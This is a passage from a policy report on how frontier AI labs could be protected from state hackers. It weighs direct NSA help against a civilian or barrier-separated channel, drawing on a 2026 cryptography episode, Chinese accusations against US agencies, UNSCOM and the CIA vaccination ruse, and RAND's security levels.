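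- On Thursday, December 3, The New York Times reported the NSA's request for a pause.
- On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses.
- On Sunday, December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research.

The warnings were confusing. The NSA called the danger "significant" in an advisory, but in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office it denied any "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials or companies had briefed his firm on something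 serious. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) describes the statements of December 5 as an effort to calm things down after cryptocurrency prices plunged.

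Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement, which cleared up part of the confusion. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the paper of November 30. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

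The statement did not mention a pause or the NSA's request for one. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. It would be strange for companies to cite that argument if they had stopped their own research willingly, and their citing it is consistent with a source's remark to Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were very frustrated.

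The restrictions the NSA was weighing would go much further than a pause. People at AI companies would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see any significant discovery first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Altman, whose company had said in June that it wanted civilians to oversee AI safety, now accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

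Other people doubted the plan would work. The labs employ researchers from all over the world, so a clearance rule could shut foreign scientists out of work they had started. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. If that is right, Chinese researchers could catch up with Anthropic's October position by the end of January.

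### Shield or sword

Soghoian also told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The known facts fit a protective explanation and an offensive one about equally well.

On the protective account, the NSA did what a good defender should. No single company can fix a mathematical weakness in an encryption method. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which takes years, and in the meantime a thief who stole the labs' notes could read much private traffic. Stopping the research left less to steal. The agency then warned the public sooner than even the companies expected. Its advice is as useful abroad as in the United States, and any foreign ministry that follows it makes its own messages harder for American spies to read.

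The offensive account starts from the same warning. In its advisory, the NSA notes that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later, and the NSA presumably does the same. If a Chinese ministry switches to post-quantum encryption in 2027, its new messages are safe, but anything the NSA recorded in 2024 still has the old encryption. The warning therefore took away some of the NSA's future access but didn't protect the messages it had already recorded. Meanwhile, a small team working closely with the NSA could turn the findings into a usable attack while everyone else made no progress. A guaranteed first look would then give American code-breakers a head start on each new discovery.

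Both accounts are probably true, since the NSA tends to repair weaknesses that others could find and keep the rest for itself. Two American labs found these weaknesses independently, so the NSA had good reason to expect that a Chinese lab would find them too. Its warning fits that habit. How the NSA handled a weakness that only one lab had found, after the agency had won the right to see it first, would be more revealing.

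Giving the work to a defense-only body would be unusually difficult here. The NSA is responsible for the encryption on the most sensitive American systems, so its defenders need to know about a broken method as soon as anyone does. If a one-way barrier kept the finding out of the NSA, the military would go on using the broken method. The barrier would have to separate the NSA's own code-makers from its code-breakers, a division the agency has made and undone several times. Sending findings to a civilian agency would not guarantee separation either, since NIST once approved a random number generator that the NSA had designed, probably with a back door.

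The most useful evidence for telling the two accounts apart would be how long the NSA took to warn people after it learned of a weakness. A few weeks would suggest caution, and a year would suggest exploitation. Outsiders can't calculate the delay because Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will not publish exact dates for their discoveries. The companies could give the dates to a court or a congressional committee now and publish them once most systems have changed over.

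The terms of any first look would also be informative. The labs have so far told both CAISI and the NSA about their discoveries, so a civilian agency with no code-breakers knows about the same discoveries as the NSA and could object to a long delay. A rule that sent discoveries to the NSA alone would remove that check, as would clearances that let NSA officials choose who could work on the problem. If officials had that power, it would be useful to track whether they cleared people to design replacements as readily as people to build attacks.

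Once people have stopped using an encryption method, publishing how to break it harms only those whose old messages somebody has recorded, so secrecy meant to protect users can eventually end. A government with that aim could commit to publishing its attacks by a fixed date, such as 2030, when federal agencies are supposed to finish replacing the old encryption. Chinese mathematicians could then work out for themselves how much computing power an attack needed and whether the NSA could have carried it out in 2026. An agency that was secretly reading its archive of recorded messages would have a strong reason to ask for a later date.

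## How rivals treat bodies that are meant to be protective

Chinese officials accuse the NSA of hacking and CISA of exaggerating the danger from Chinese hackers. That is some evidence that a rival can tell a defensive agency from an offensive one. But governments make public accusations for many reasons besides believing them. Chinese investigators also describe American spies as controlling the rest of the government, which would mean CISA has little independence.

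### Who accuses which agency of what

The longest Chinese accusations come from the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a technical body linked to the police ministry. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency, has published others, and foreign ministry spokespeople repeat accusations from both bodies. Russia's best-known accusation came from the FSB, its domestic security service, which also hacks foreign targets.

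| Date | Accuser | American body | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Russian foreign ministry | Cyber Command, by implication | Making cyberwar more likely, after its commander acknowledged offensive operations in support of Ukraine |
| June 2023 | FSB | NSA | Hacking thousands of iPhones with Apple's help, which Apple denied |
| April 2024 | CVERC | NSA, CISA, FBI | Inventing a Chinese threat to win bigger budgets |
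| July 2024 | CVERC | NSA, FBI, CIA | Hacking Chinese organizations; the NSA and FBI also directed a disinformation campaign |
| July 2024 | CVERC | Department of Homeland Security | Taking part in that campaign |
| October 2024 | CVERC | NSA, CIA | Hacking other countries and disguising who did it |
| October 2024 | CVERC | CISA | Shielding Microsoft and CrowdStrike from blame |
| April 2025 | Police in Harbin | NSA | Attacking the Asian Winter Games and local infrastructure |
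| October 2025 | MSS | NSA | Hacking the National Time Service Center |
| August 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry | NSA | Preparing to sabotage Chinese infrastructure |

The Time Service Center, in Xi'an, keeps China's official time, on which banks, power grids and phone networks depend. Fortune (2025) reported the MSS's allegations that in 2022 the NSA exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from the center's staff, and that it used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the center. Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, lists the damage such an attack could do, from power cuts to failed space launches.

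The MSS described stolen data and possible damage, but no sabotage. By August 2026, however, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian was calling the case preparation for large-scale sabotage, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Lin complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation. If the intrusion happened, Chinese officials may not have known its purpose, and assuming the worst also suited them politically.

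### The Volt Typhoon reports

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI jointly warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had kept access to American critical infrastructure (CISA, 2024). CVERC replied with three reports that year, written with a national laboratory and the Chinese security company 360.

In the first, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), CVERC argued that the group was probably a ransomware gang. It noted that the heads of the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the White House cyber office had testified to Congress about the Chinese threat on January 31, days before the president's budget request was due. The request included $3 billion for CISA, an increase of $103 million. CVERC added that the NSA, as part of a department with an $850 billion budget, had never needed to worry about money. On this theory, CISA had a stronger motive to lie than the NSA.

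In its second report, published in July, CVERC said that the NSA and FBI had directed the campaign and that Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had joined in, according to CGTN's *U.S. fabrication of 'Volt Typhoon' to smear China* (2024), a summary by Chinese state television. CVERC also counted more than 45 million American cyberattacks on China since May 2023, a total that presumably includes automated probes, and attributed the tools to the CIA, NSA and FBI. Yang's *Report says US fabricated 'Volt Typhoon' for funding* (2024) also describes intelligence agencies planning the campaign with help from other agencies.

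CVERC discussed CISA at more length in *Volt Typhoon III*, published in October 2024. That July, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, had crashed millions of Windows computers. CVERC accused CISA of "abnormal 'leniency'" toward CrowdStrike and Microsoft. It also accused CISA of changing the subject when its director, Jen Easterly, called the failure a "dress rehearsal" for Volt Typhoon attacks, but it did not accuse CISA of hacking anyone.

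CVERC treated Britain's NCSC more harshly, accusing it of working with the NSA and FBI to steal data from undersea cables. The surveillance programs CVERC describes became public in 2013, three years before the NCSC opened. CVERC seems to have treated the NCSC and GCHQ as the same body, which they roughly are under British law.

CVERC also described "hunt forward" operations as reconnaissance and infiltration near America's adversaries. In these operations, Cyber Command sends teams at a foreign government's invitation to look for intruders on its networks. American officials call this defensive work, but CVERC took it for an attack. It is the closest existing parallel to NSA staff guarding an AI lab, because the organization protecting the networks also carries out attacks. CISA was instead accused of propaganda for its defensive work, which gives some support for using a defense-only body.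 But hunt forward teams work abroad, sometimes close to a rival's borders, so they might alarm China regardless of who sent them.

A simpler possible explanation is that the pattern reflects which material has leaked. CVERC relies heavily on the NSA documents that Snowden leaked and on the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017. Nobody has leaked any hacking tools from CISA, so a propagandist who relied only on leaked material would also have blamed the NSA and CIA for hacking and found something else to say about CISA.

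CVERC's account of how the US government works is more discouraging for the proposal. According to CGTN, CVERC claimed that intelligence agencies "abused their administrative powers to manipulate" security companies and other government bodies. Anyone who believed this would expect the NSA to get what it wanted from CISA regardless of the law.

### What the accusations reveal about private beliefs

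The Volt Typhoon reports were partly aimed at Americans. In April 2024 Congress extended Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. *China's Influence Ops*, by the American security company SentinelOne, describes the October report as an attempt to weaken support for American surveillance by stirring up debate over that law. SentinelOne found no new evidence in the report for CVERC's claims. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) noted that two of the three companies whose research CVERC had cited in July said it had misrepresented their work. John Fokker of Trellix, another security company, told The Record that China was probably trying to change how people saw Chinese threats.

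China's foreign ministry endorsed the reports. It promoted the July report on social media, blaming the intelligence community "along with other federal agencies". The day after the October report appeared, the ministry repeated the ransomware theory in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). These statements don't show what Chinese diplomats privately thought of CISA, because the budget story embarrasses Washington whether they considered the agency harmless or a front for the NSA. Classified Chinese assessments of CISA would be much better evidence, but none is public.

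### Reactions to the events of 2026

Chinese commentators' published reactions to the June directives deal mostly with regulation and military use. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of "Voluntary"* (2026) treats the executive order as a policy compromise and points to the 30-day limit on government review. A later analysis by Fudan University (2026) describes NSPM-11 as an instruction to the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

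People's Daily Online (2026) republished an article from the Chinese military's news site that described the order as an effort to strengthen cyber defense. The accompanying pictures showed an American combat drone, an uncrewed warship and a driverless army vehicle. The commentator Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026), writing on the website of the Russian nationalist newspaper Zavtra, gave a straightforward account of NSPM-11, including the instruction that Rudd and Hegseth help companies prevent the theft of their models. These writers understood the stated purpose of the help, but repeating it doesn't mean they believed it.

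In September CISA signed the distillation advisory with the NSA and FBI, which gave China's foreign ministry a chance to respond differently to a defensive agency. Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, said that she had not read the reports and that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that the ministry did not address any of the allegations against particular companies. CISA's signature made no visible difference, but it would have been hard for Mao to criticize one agency and spare another when all three had signed the same document.

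The most useful reaction came from Shen Yi, who directs an institute on cyberspace governance at Fudan. He discussed the five mission centers planned in the NSA's reorganization in Global Times' *NSA's reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward 'systemic competition'* (2026). Shen argued that the "changing organizational logic" deserved more attention, and that Washington was combining work it had once kept separate. As further evidence, he noted that CISA appeared beside the NSA and FBI on the distillation advisory. He also cautioned that the reorganization didn't prove that any particular attack had begun.

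At least one Chinese expert, Shen, draws conclusions from American organization charts. That is mildly encouraging, since earlier evidence suggested that a reorganization might go unnoticed. But Shen saw only integration in the plan, even though it would also put cybersecurity and global intelligence in separate centers, each with its own director. He also gave more weight to CISA's association with the NSA on one public document than to its place in a different department.

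Chinese officials seem more worried about the models than about who guards them. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. A month earlier, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private Chinese fear of a model that China could not access.

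Neither Beijing nor Moscow seems to have responded officially to the cryptography news in the first days of December. If they do, they could describe the NSA's advice to replace old encryption as a warning or as a trick. They could also follow the advice without comment, which would be stronger evidence of trust in the mathematics than any statement, though not of trust in the NSA.

### Where a software flaw goes in China

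Chinese officials may judge American arrangements partly by their own. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies that supply network products in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also bar researchers from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organization except the product's maker.

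The rules do not mention the MSS. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how it gets the reports anyway in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank:

1. The company reports the flaw to the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry shares the report with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team.
3. CNCERT/CC shares it with partner organizations. These include a regional office of the MSS bureau that handles technical work, and Beijing Topsec, a security company with past links to military hackers.

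Chinese authorities enforce the duty to report software flaws to the government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that any particular flaw reached hackers this way. Older evidence suggests a similar pattern. The MSS runs its own vulnerability database, and the American company Recorded Future found in 2017 that it tended to be slow to publish dangerous flaws that Chinese hackers might be using. In 2018, the company found that the database's managers had changed at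 least 267 publication dates, apparently to hide the delays.

Foreign companies have responded by trusting Chinese defenders less. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws so they can protect their customers as soon as a patch comes out. In August 2025, after a hacking campaign against its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to those in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Some of the Chinese companies presumably wanted the code only for defense, but Microsoft could not check where else it would go, so it treated them all as a risk.

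### Whether officials in such a system would believe in separation

A Chinese official who knows that CNCERT/CC's reports reach the MSS may well assume that CISA's reports reach the NSA. The assumption would be partly right, because under American law much of the threat data that companies share goes automatically to the Department of Defense. And because a 2017 Chinese law obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, the official might find an American promise that a civilian agency could refuse an NSA request naive or dishonest.

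But people who work in a system that combines defense and offense also know that its agencies compete. China's industry ministry built its own vulnerability database although the MSS already had one, and departments everywhere guard their information. A Chinese official might accept that CISA withholds information from the NSA out of rivalry, even without believing that it does so on principle. If so, evidence of disputes between the agencies, such as a lost vote over disclosing a flaw, could persuade the official more than a statute.

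Nobody seems to have tested either possibility. The experiment outlined earlier could do so with little extra effort by asking half the Chinese respondents about China's reporting rules before they read about the American lab, and the other half afterwards. If people who had just thought about the MSS were less willing to believe that CISA is independent, projection would be part of the problem.

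### The UN norm on emergency response teams

Governments have agreed, at least on paper, that cyber defenders deserve separate treatment. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted a voluntary norm on computer emergency response teams, which help organizations deal with cyberattacks. The norm is that states should not knowingly harm the systems of another country's authorized teams or use their own teams for "malicious international activity". The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

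The norm resembles the wartime rules that protect medics from attack and bar them from taking part in one. Those rules work only if the other side can recognize a medic, and the norm likewise assumes that outsiders can tell a response team from a hacking unit. A second UN group tried to make this easier in 2021 by suggesting that governments publicly promise not to misuse their teams and explain how the teams' functions differ from other government work.

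Neither group required a team to be outside a spy agency. Britain's national team is part of GCHQ, and the FSB runs Russia's. The norm also doesn't settle what happens to information, which is the problem that matters most for AI labs. A team that tells its country's hackers about a flaw has not attacked anyone itself, so a government could claim to be complying. China is straining the norm in this way if MSS hackers use flaws that companies reported to CNCERT/CC, and the United States would be too if the NSA exploited flaws it learned of through CISA.

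Compliance is hard to judge. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a government using its national response team to attack another country. States have been less careful to avoid targeting these teams. In 2021 the Associated Press reported that suspected Russian hackers had broken into the email accounts of Homeland Security staff who hunted for foreign intruders. A government that only read a team's email could argue that it had not harmed the team's systems. In early 2024 hackers broke into two of CISA's own systems through flaws in Ivanti software, and CISA took the systems offline without publicly naming a culprit.

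The teams' international standing has also suffered. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the global association of response teams, FIRST, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members even though they were labeled defensive.

### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

Outside cyberspace, American intelligence has used protective bodies as cover. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few experts of its own, so governments lent it people and equipment.

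In 1996 UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons programs, began installing cameras at Iraqi sites, with relay stations that sent the pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 The Washington Post's Barton Gellman reported that American intelligence operatives were among the technicians who built and maintained the system. He reported that, without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders, they had hidden antennas in the relay stations that picked up Iraqi military communications.

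UNSCOM had separately been listening to Iraqi communications, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. That was closer to its job, but it would have made the American operation harder to notice, because an inspector who saw listening equipment could reasonably have thought it belonged to the inspection.

Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years. Western officials treated the accusation as an excuse for obstruction. It often was, since Iraq did conceal documents and equipment, but it was also partly true. Chinese accusations against the NSA deserve the same caution, because a government can exaggerate for its own purposes and still be right about some of the spying.

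The harm the espionage reports did to UNSCOM is hard to separate from the effects of other events. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and the reports came out over the next few months. Iraq might have kept the inspectors out because of the bombing alone. But the reports made UNSCOM very hard to defend at the UN, and the Security Council replaced it a year later.

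The new commission, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that nothing go back to them. This was a one-way barrier of the kind discussed earlier, built by people who had just seen what happened without one. It is less clear that the barrier reassured Iraq. The inspectors returned in November 2002 while the United States was threatening to invade, so Saddam Hussein had a strong reason to admit them whether or not he trusted them.

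Technicians on loan to UNSCOM deceived its leaders, which is worrying for a defense-only body. NSA employees can work at CISA on similar terms, so CISA's director could sincerely promise that nothing from an AI lab had reached US government hackers and still be wrong.

### A sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town, hoping to get DNA from children in the house. The drive began in a poorer neighborhood to look genuine, but its staff moved on without giving the children there their second dose. The plan apparently failed to get the DNA, and The Guardian exposed it in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

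The Pakistani Taliban used the story to claim that vaccination campaigns were a Western plot. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann measured the effect on vaccination in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Comparing districts helps rule out other causes that would have reduced vaccination across the whole country. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20% for each standard deviation of additional support, roughly the gap between an average district and one where Islamist parties were clearly stronger than usual.

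The estimate combines the effects of the ruse and the propaganda about it, which are hard to separate. Other causes also mattered. Pakistan's polio cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 306 in 2014, after militant commanders had banned vaccination in parts of the northwest, partly to protest American drone strikes. Gunmen also began murdering polio workers in December 2012.

Distrust over a hepatitis vaccination drive run for the CIA spread to polio workers who had no part in it, because parents could not tell one vaccinator from another. It spread furthest where people already tended to assume bad intentions, as the experiments on suspicious observers would predict.

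In January 2013 the deans of 12 American public health schools protested to President Obama about the CIA's use of a vaccination program as cover. Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programs or their workers, and not to seek or exploit genetic material obtained through them. The pledge applies worldwide, but it covers only the CIA and only vaccination. A later director could change the policy, and outsiders can't check whether the agency follows it. A promise by the NSA never to use lab protection as cover would have the same weaknesses.

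Pakistani parents could refuse the vaccine and Iraq could expel the inspectors, but Chinese leaders cannot turn away the people defending an American lab, and they would be glad to see the lab lose that protection. The lab and its foreign customers could reject the help, and they would probably react first if someone caught a CISA employee passing the lab's security flaws to the NSA. Chinese hackers would then find it easier to steal from the lab.

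A breach of this separation would also damage the NSA's reputation less than CISA's. Chinese officials already call the NSA a hacking agency, so another case would only confirm what they say. Even China's CVERC, however, has accused CISA of nothing worse than propaganda and favoritism. Suspicion of CISA could then spread to the foreign agencies that publish security advice with it, such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, much as suspicion spread from one CIA hepatitis vaccination drive to polio workers across Pakistan.

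## What protecting a lab requires, and how a separate channel could be built

AI labs would lose some protection if the NSA were kept away from them. Much of the work of protecting a lab doesn't need an agency that hacks, but warnings from foreign intelligence and realistic test attacks are hard to get anywhere else.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of lab security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should usually stop:

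1. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. The lab needs only the basics, such as multifactor login and security training for new staff.
2. SL2 stops professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. The lab keeps its weights on servers instead of laptops and has outsiders test its defenses.
3. SL3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and a thief has to get past two independent layers of defense.
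4. SL4 stops most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and there are four layers.
5. SL5 stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Apart from the copies that serve customers, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and there are eight layers.

The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each of the 38 ways of stealing weights was for each class of attacker. If a method scored above 1 for some class, the level meant to stop that class had to include a defense against that method. Eight methods seemed out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for state hackers, so defenses against those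 methods appear only at SL4 or SL5. The researchers then revised the lists in several rounds with the experts.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split over the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a competent civilian agency could protect a lab without the NSA, and if the second is right, even the NSA couldn't protect it. The case for the NSA therefore depends on a view between these two, such as RAND's. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly expects that companies may need their country's intelligence agencies at SL5 and the upper end of SL4.

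A nonprofit task force has since begun turning SL5 into detailed rules. In the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on the default path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

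Many of the draft's rules come from existing government standards, which helps anyone who wants to keep the NSA out. For example, a lab would build its secure rooms to the intelligence agencies' construction standard and link its sites through two encryption devices from different suppliers, as the NSA advises. It could do both without admitting any NSA employees. Chinese engineers can also read many of the same documents. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its own staff well enough or needs the government to do it.

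### Which jobs need an agency that hacks

Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a protector's powers may matter as much as its skills. It examined seven American systems that make private organizations protect dangerous or sensitive things, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants and medical records, and included interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The systems worked better when they had a capable lead body, clear requirements, inspections and real penalties.

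Mitch and colleagues then compared four arrangements for AI. They gave the highest security rating to a law that a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce, with NSA or CISA testers attacking the labs to check compliance. They rated voluntary cooperation lowest because it covers only certain areas and the firms that take part. NSPM-11 relies on voluntary cooperation. A civilian regulator that can order repairs might therefore protect a lab better than NSA advisers whom the lab can ignore, although the regulator might still need to borrow the NSA's testers.

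Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, also wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The paper sets out a national program and names agencies for nearly every task. Civilian and research agencies would do most of the work. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. The intelligence agencies would also collect and share warnings, and an NSA center would help audit the labs' software.

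CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wanted the NSA and CAISI to lead efforts to explore how companies could reach the highest levels of security. It argued that protecting a model while millions of strangers use it is a hard technical problem that could take years to solve, and that the government already knows how to run secure facilities. CAISI already leads a group on testing AI models that includes the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CSET also warned that too much government secrecy about what AI can do would risk mistrust abroad, which is a reason to put CAISI, the civilian partner, in charge of whatever the two agencies can publish.

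The table below sorts the main kinds of help. It draws on Nevo's assignments, but the middle column is a judgment.

| Kind of help | Does it need an offensive agency? | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and network standards | No | NIST, using rules the NSA has already written |
| Hardware research | No | The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military's research agency |
| Secure data centers | No, apart from warnings about spies | The Energy Department |
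| Staff vetting | Only to check names against secret files | CISA and the agency that handles security clearances |
| Test attacks | For the most realistic ones | CISA or private firms, with the NSA for the rest |
| Warnings from foreign intelligence | Yes to collect them, no to deliver them | The NSA, directly or through another body |

Vetting lab staff may be easier to separate from offensive missions than it looks. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a lab could send the government a list of names and get back a pass or fail for each. A program that once checked chemical plant staff against the terrorist watch list found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Spy agencies that helped with such checks would learn who works at a lab, but nothing about flaws in its servers. The main difficulties are the backlog at the clearance agency and the labs' reliance on foreign researchers,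 who can't get full clearances.

Test attacks are harder to separate from offensive missions. A defense-only body can run long and serious tests, as CISA did when its testers spent eight months attacking a civilian federal agency while imitating a foreign state. But some government teams have an advantage because they can copy methods they know from secret intelligence. AI probably narrows part of this gap. *After Mythos*, a plan for frontier AI from the think tank IAPS, proposes that CISA and the NSA use AI to run many more test attacks on federal networks. The labs own some of the best hacking models, and a civilian team with access to one could find many flaws that used to take NSA specialists, though the model wouldn't show the team which methods a particular Chinese unit prefers.

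Warnings are the hardest case because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, AI developers lack the classified intelligence that governments have. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An agency that relied on public reports would miss those attacks too.

Secret warnings can add little to a company's own defenses. In 2011 the Pentagon began a trial in which internet providers used the NSA's "signatures", patterns that identify malicious code, to protect defense contractors. Pentagon officials said the trial had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. But a Carnegie Mellon University study, described in Benton's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, found that the early signatures were "stale when deployed" and that many blocked nothing the companies couldn't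 have blocked themselves. Companies with weak defenses stood to gain most. A frontier lab with a good security team would probably benefit more from one specific warning about an attack on the lab than from a stream of signatures.

### One warning under four designs

Suppose the NSA has broken into a foreign intelligence service's computers and learns, at 9 a.m. on a Monday, that the service has hacked a company that makes cooling software for an AI lab. The intruders have hidden malicious code in an update that the lab will install late Tuesday night. The software, which data centers in China also use, has an older, unreported flaw that anyone who examines it closely will find.

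With direct NSA help, the agency's staff at the lab hear from their colleagues by 11 a.m., and the lab cancels the update by noon. The staff help examine the software and find the older flaw on Wednesday. The NSA's hackers can know about it the same day, and the agency can argue for keeping it secret. The staff may also have other duties. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports that an NSA and Cyber Command task force is working out how to run commercial AI models on top secret networks. Most of the task force's technical expertise will come from the NSA's AI Security Center, which NSPM-11 assigned to protect the labs.

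An information barrier needn't slow the warning. The NSA staff at the lab still hear by 11 a.m., but they record what they find on a separate computer system that the rest of the agency can't open. They report the older flaw to the software's maker on Wednesday, and the NSA's hackers learn of it when everyone else does. This would be a big change from normal practice. When a defense contractor reports a break-in to DC3, the Pentagon's cyber crime center, a copy is available to other parts of the government within two hours. Details that identify the company can be shared more widely for "national security purposes".

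If a civilian agency delivers the warning, NSA analysts first have to rewrite it to hide how they got the information. Say that takes until 3 p.m. They send it to CISA, CISA calls the lab at 5 p.m., and the lab cancels the update with a day to spare. If the lab had planned to install the update on Monday afternoon, the warning would have come too late. CISA's engineers report the older flaw to the maker and tell the NSA nothing. The NSA can still see from inside the foreign service's computers whether the attack failed. But if the lab finds a second piece of malicious code that only NSA analysts would recognize, nobody may ask them about it.

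The United States has tried something close to this relay. In early 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over from the Pentagon the job of sending threat information to the internet providers in the contractor trial. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2012), the providers had to send little back. With the contractor's permission, a provider could report that an attack had occurred, in limited detail, but DHS could pass that report on to the Pentagon. Mitch and colleagues' plan for AI labs has a similar return path, in which a lead agency anonymizes what the labs find and shares it with the intelligence agencies. A one-way relay would have to close that path, and Congress would have to change the 2015 information-sharing law, under which companies' threat data goes to the Pentagon.

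A fully separate civilian body, with its own analysts and testers, would get no warning from the NSA. Its staff might catch the malicious code by testing the update before Tuesday night. If not, they might notice strange network traffic weeks later. A government would be unlikely to stick to this design. A president who learned that the NSA had seen a theft coming and said nothing would order it to speak up next time. Chinese officials would expect that, so the rule might not reassure them much even before anyone broke it.

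| Design | Protection | Cost | What a rival could verify | How the government could secretly reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct NSA help | Best, especially against fast attacks | Low, since the staff exist | Almost nothing | It has nothing to reverse |
| NSA help behind a barrier | Nearly as good | Moderate, for separate systems and inspectors | The written rule, and some of the flaws reported | A conversation between colleagues |
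| Civilian relay | Good if the warning comes a day or so early | High, for a large skilled staff | The law, the budget, and some of the flaws reported | A phone call, or NSA staff on loan |
| Fully separate body | Weakest against the best state hackers | Highest, since it needs its own intelligence analysts too | Much the same as for the relay | A hidden channel in either direction |

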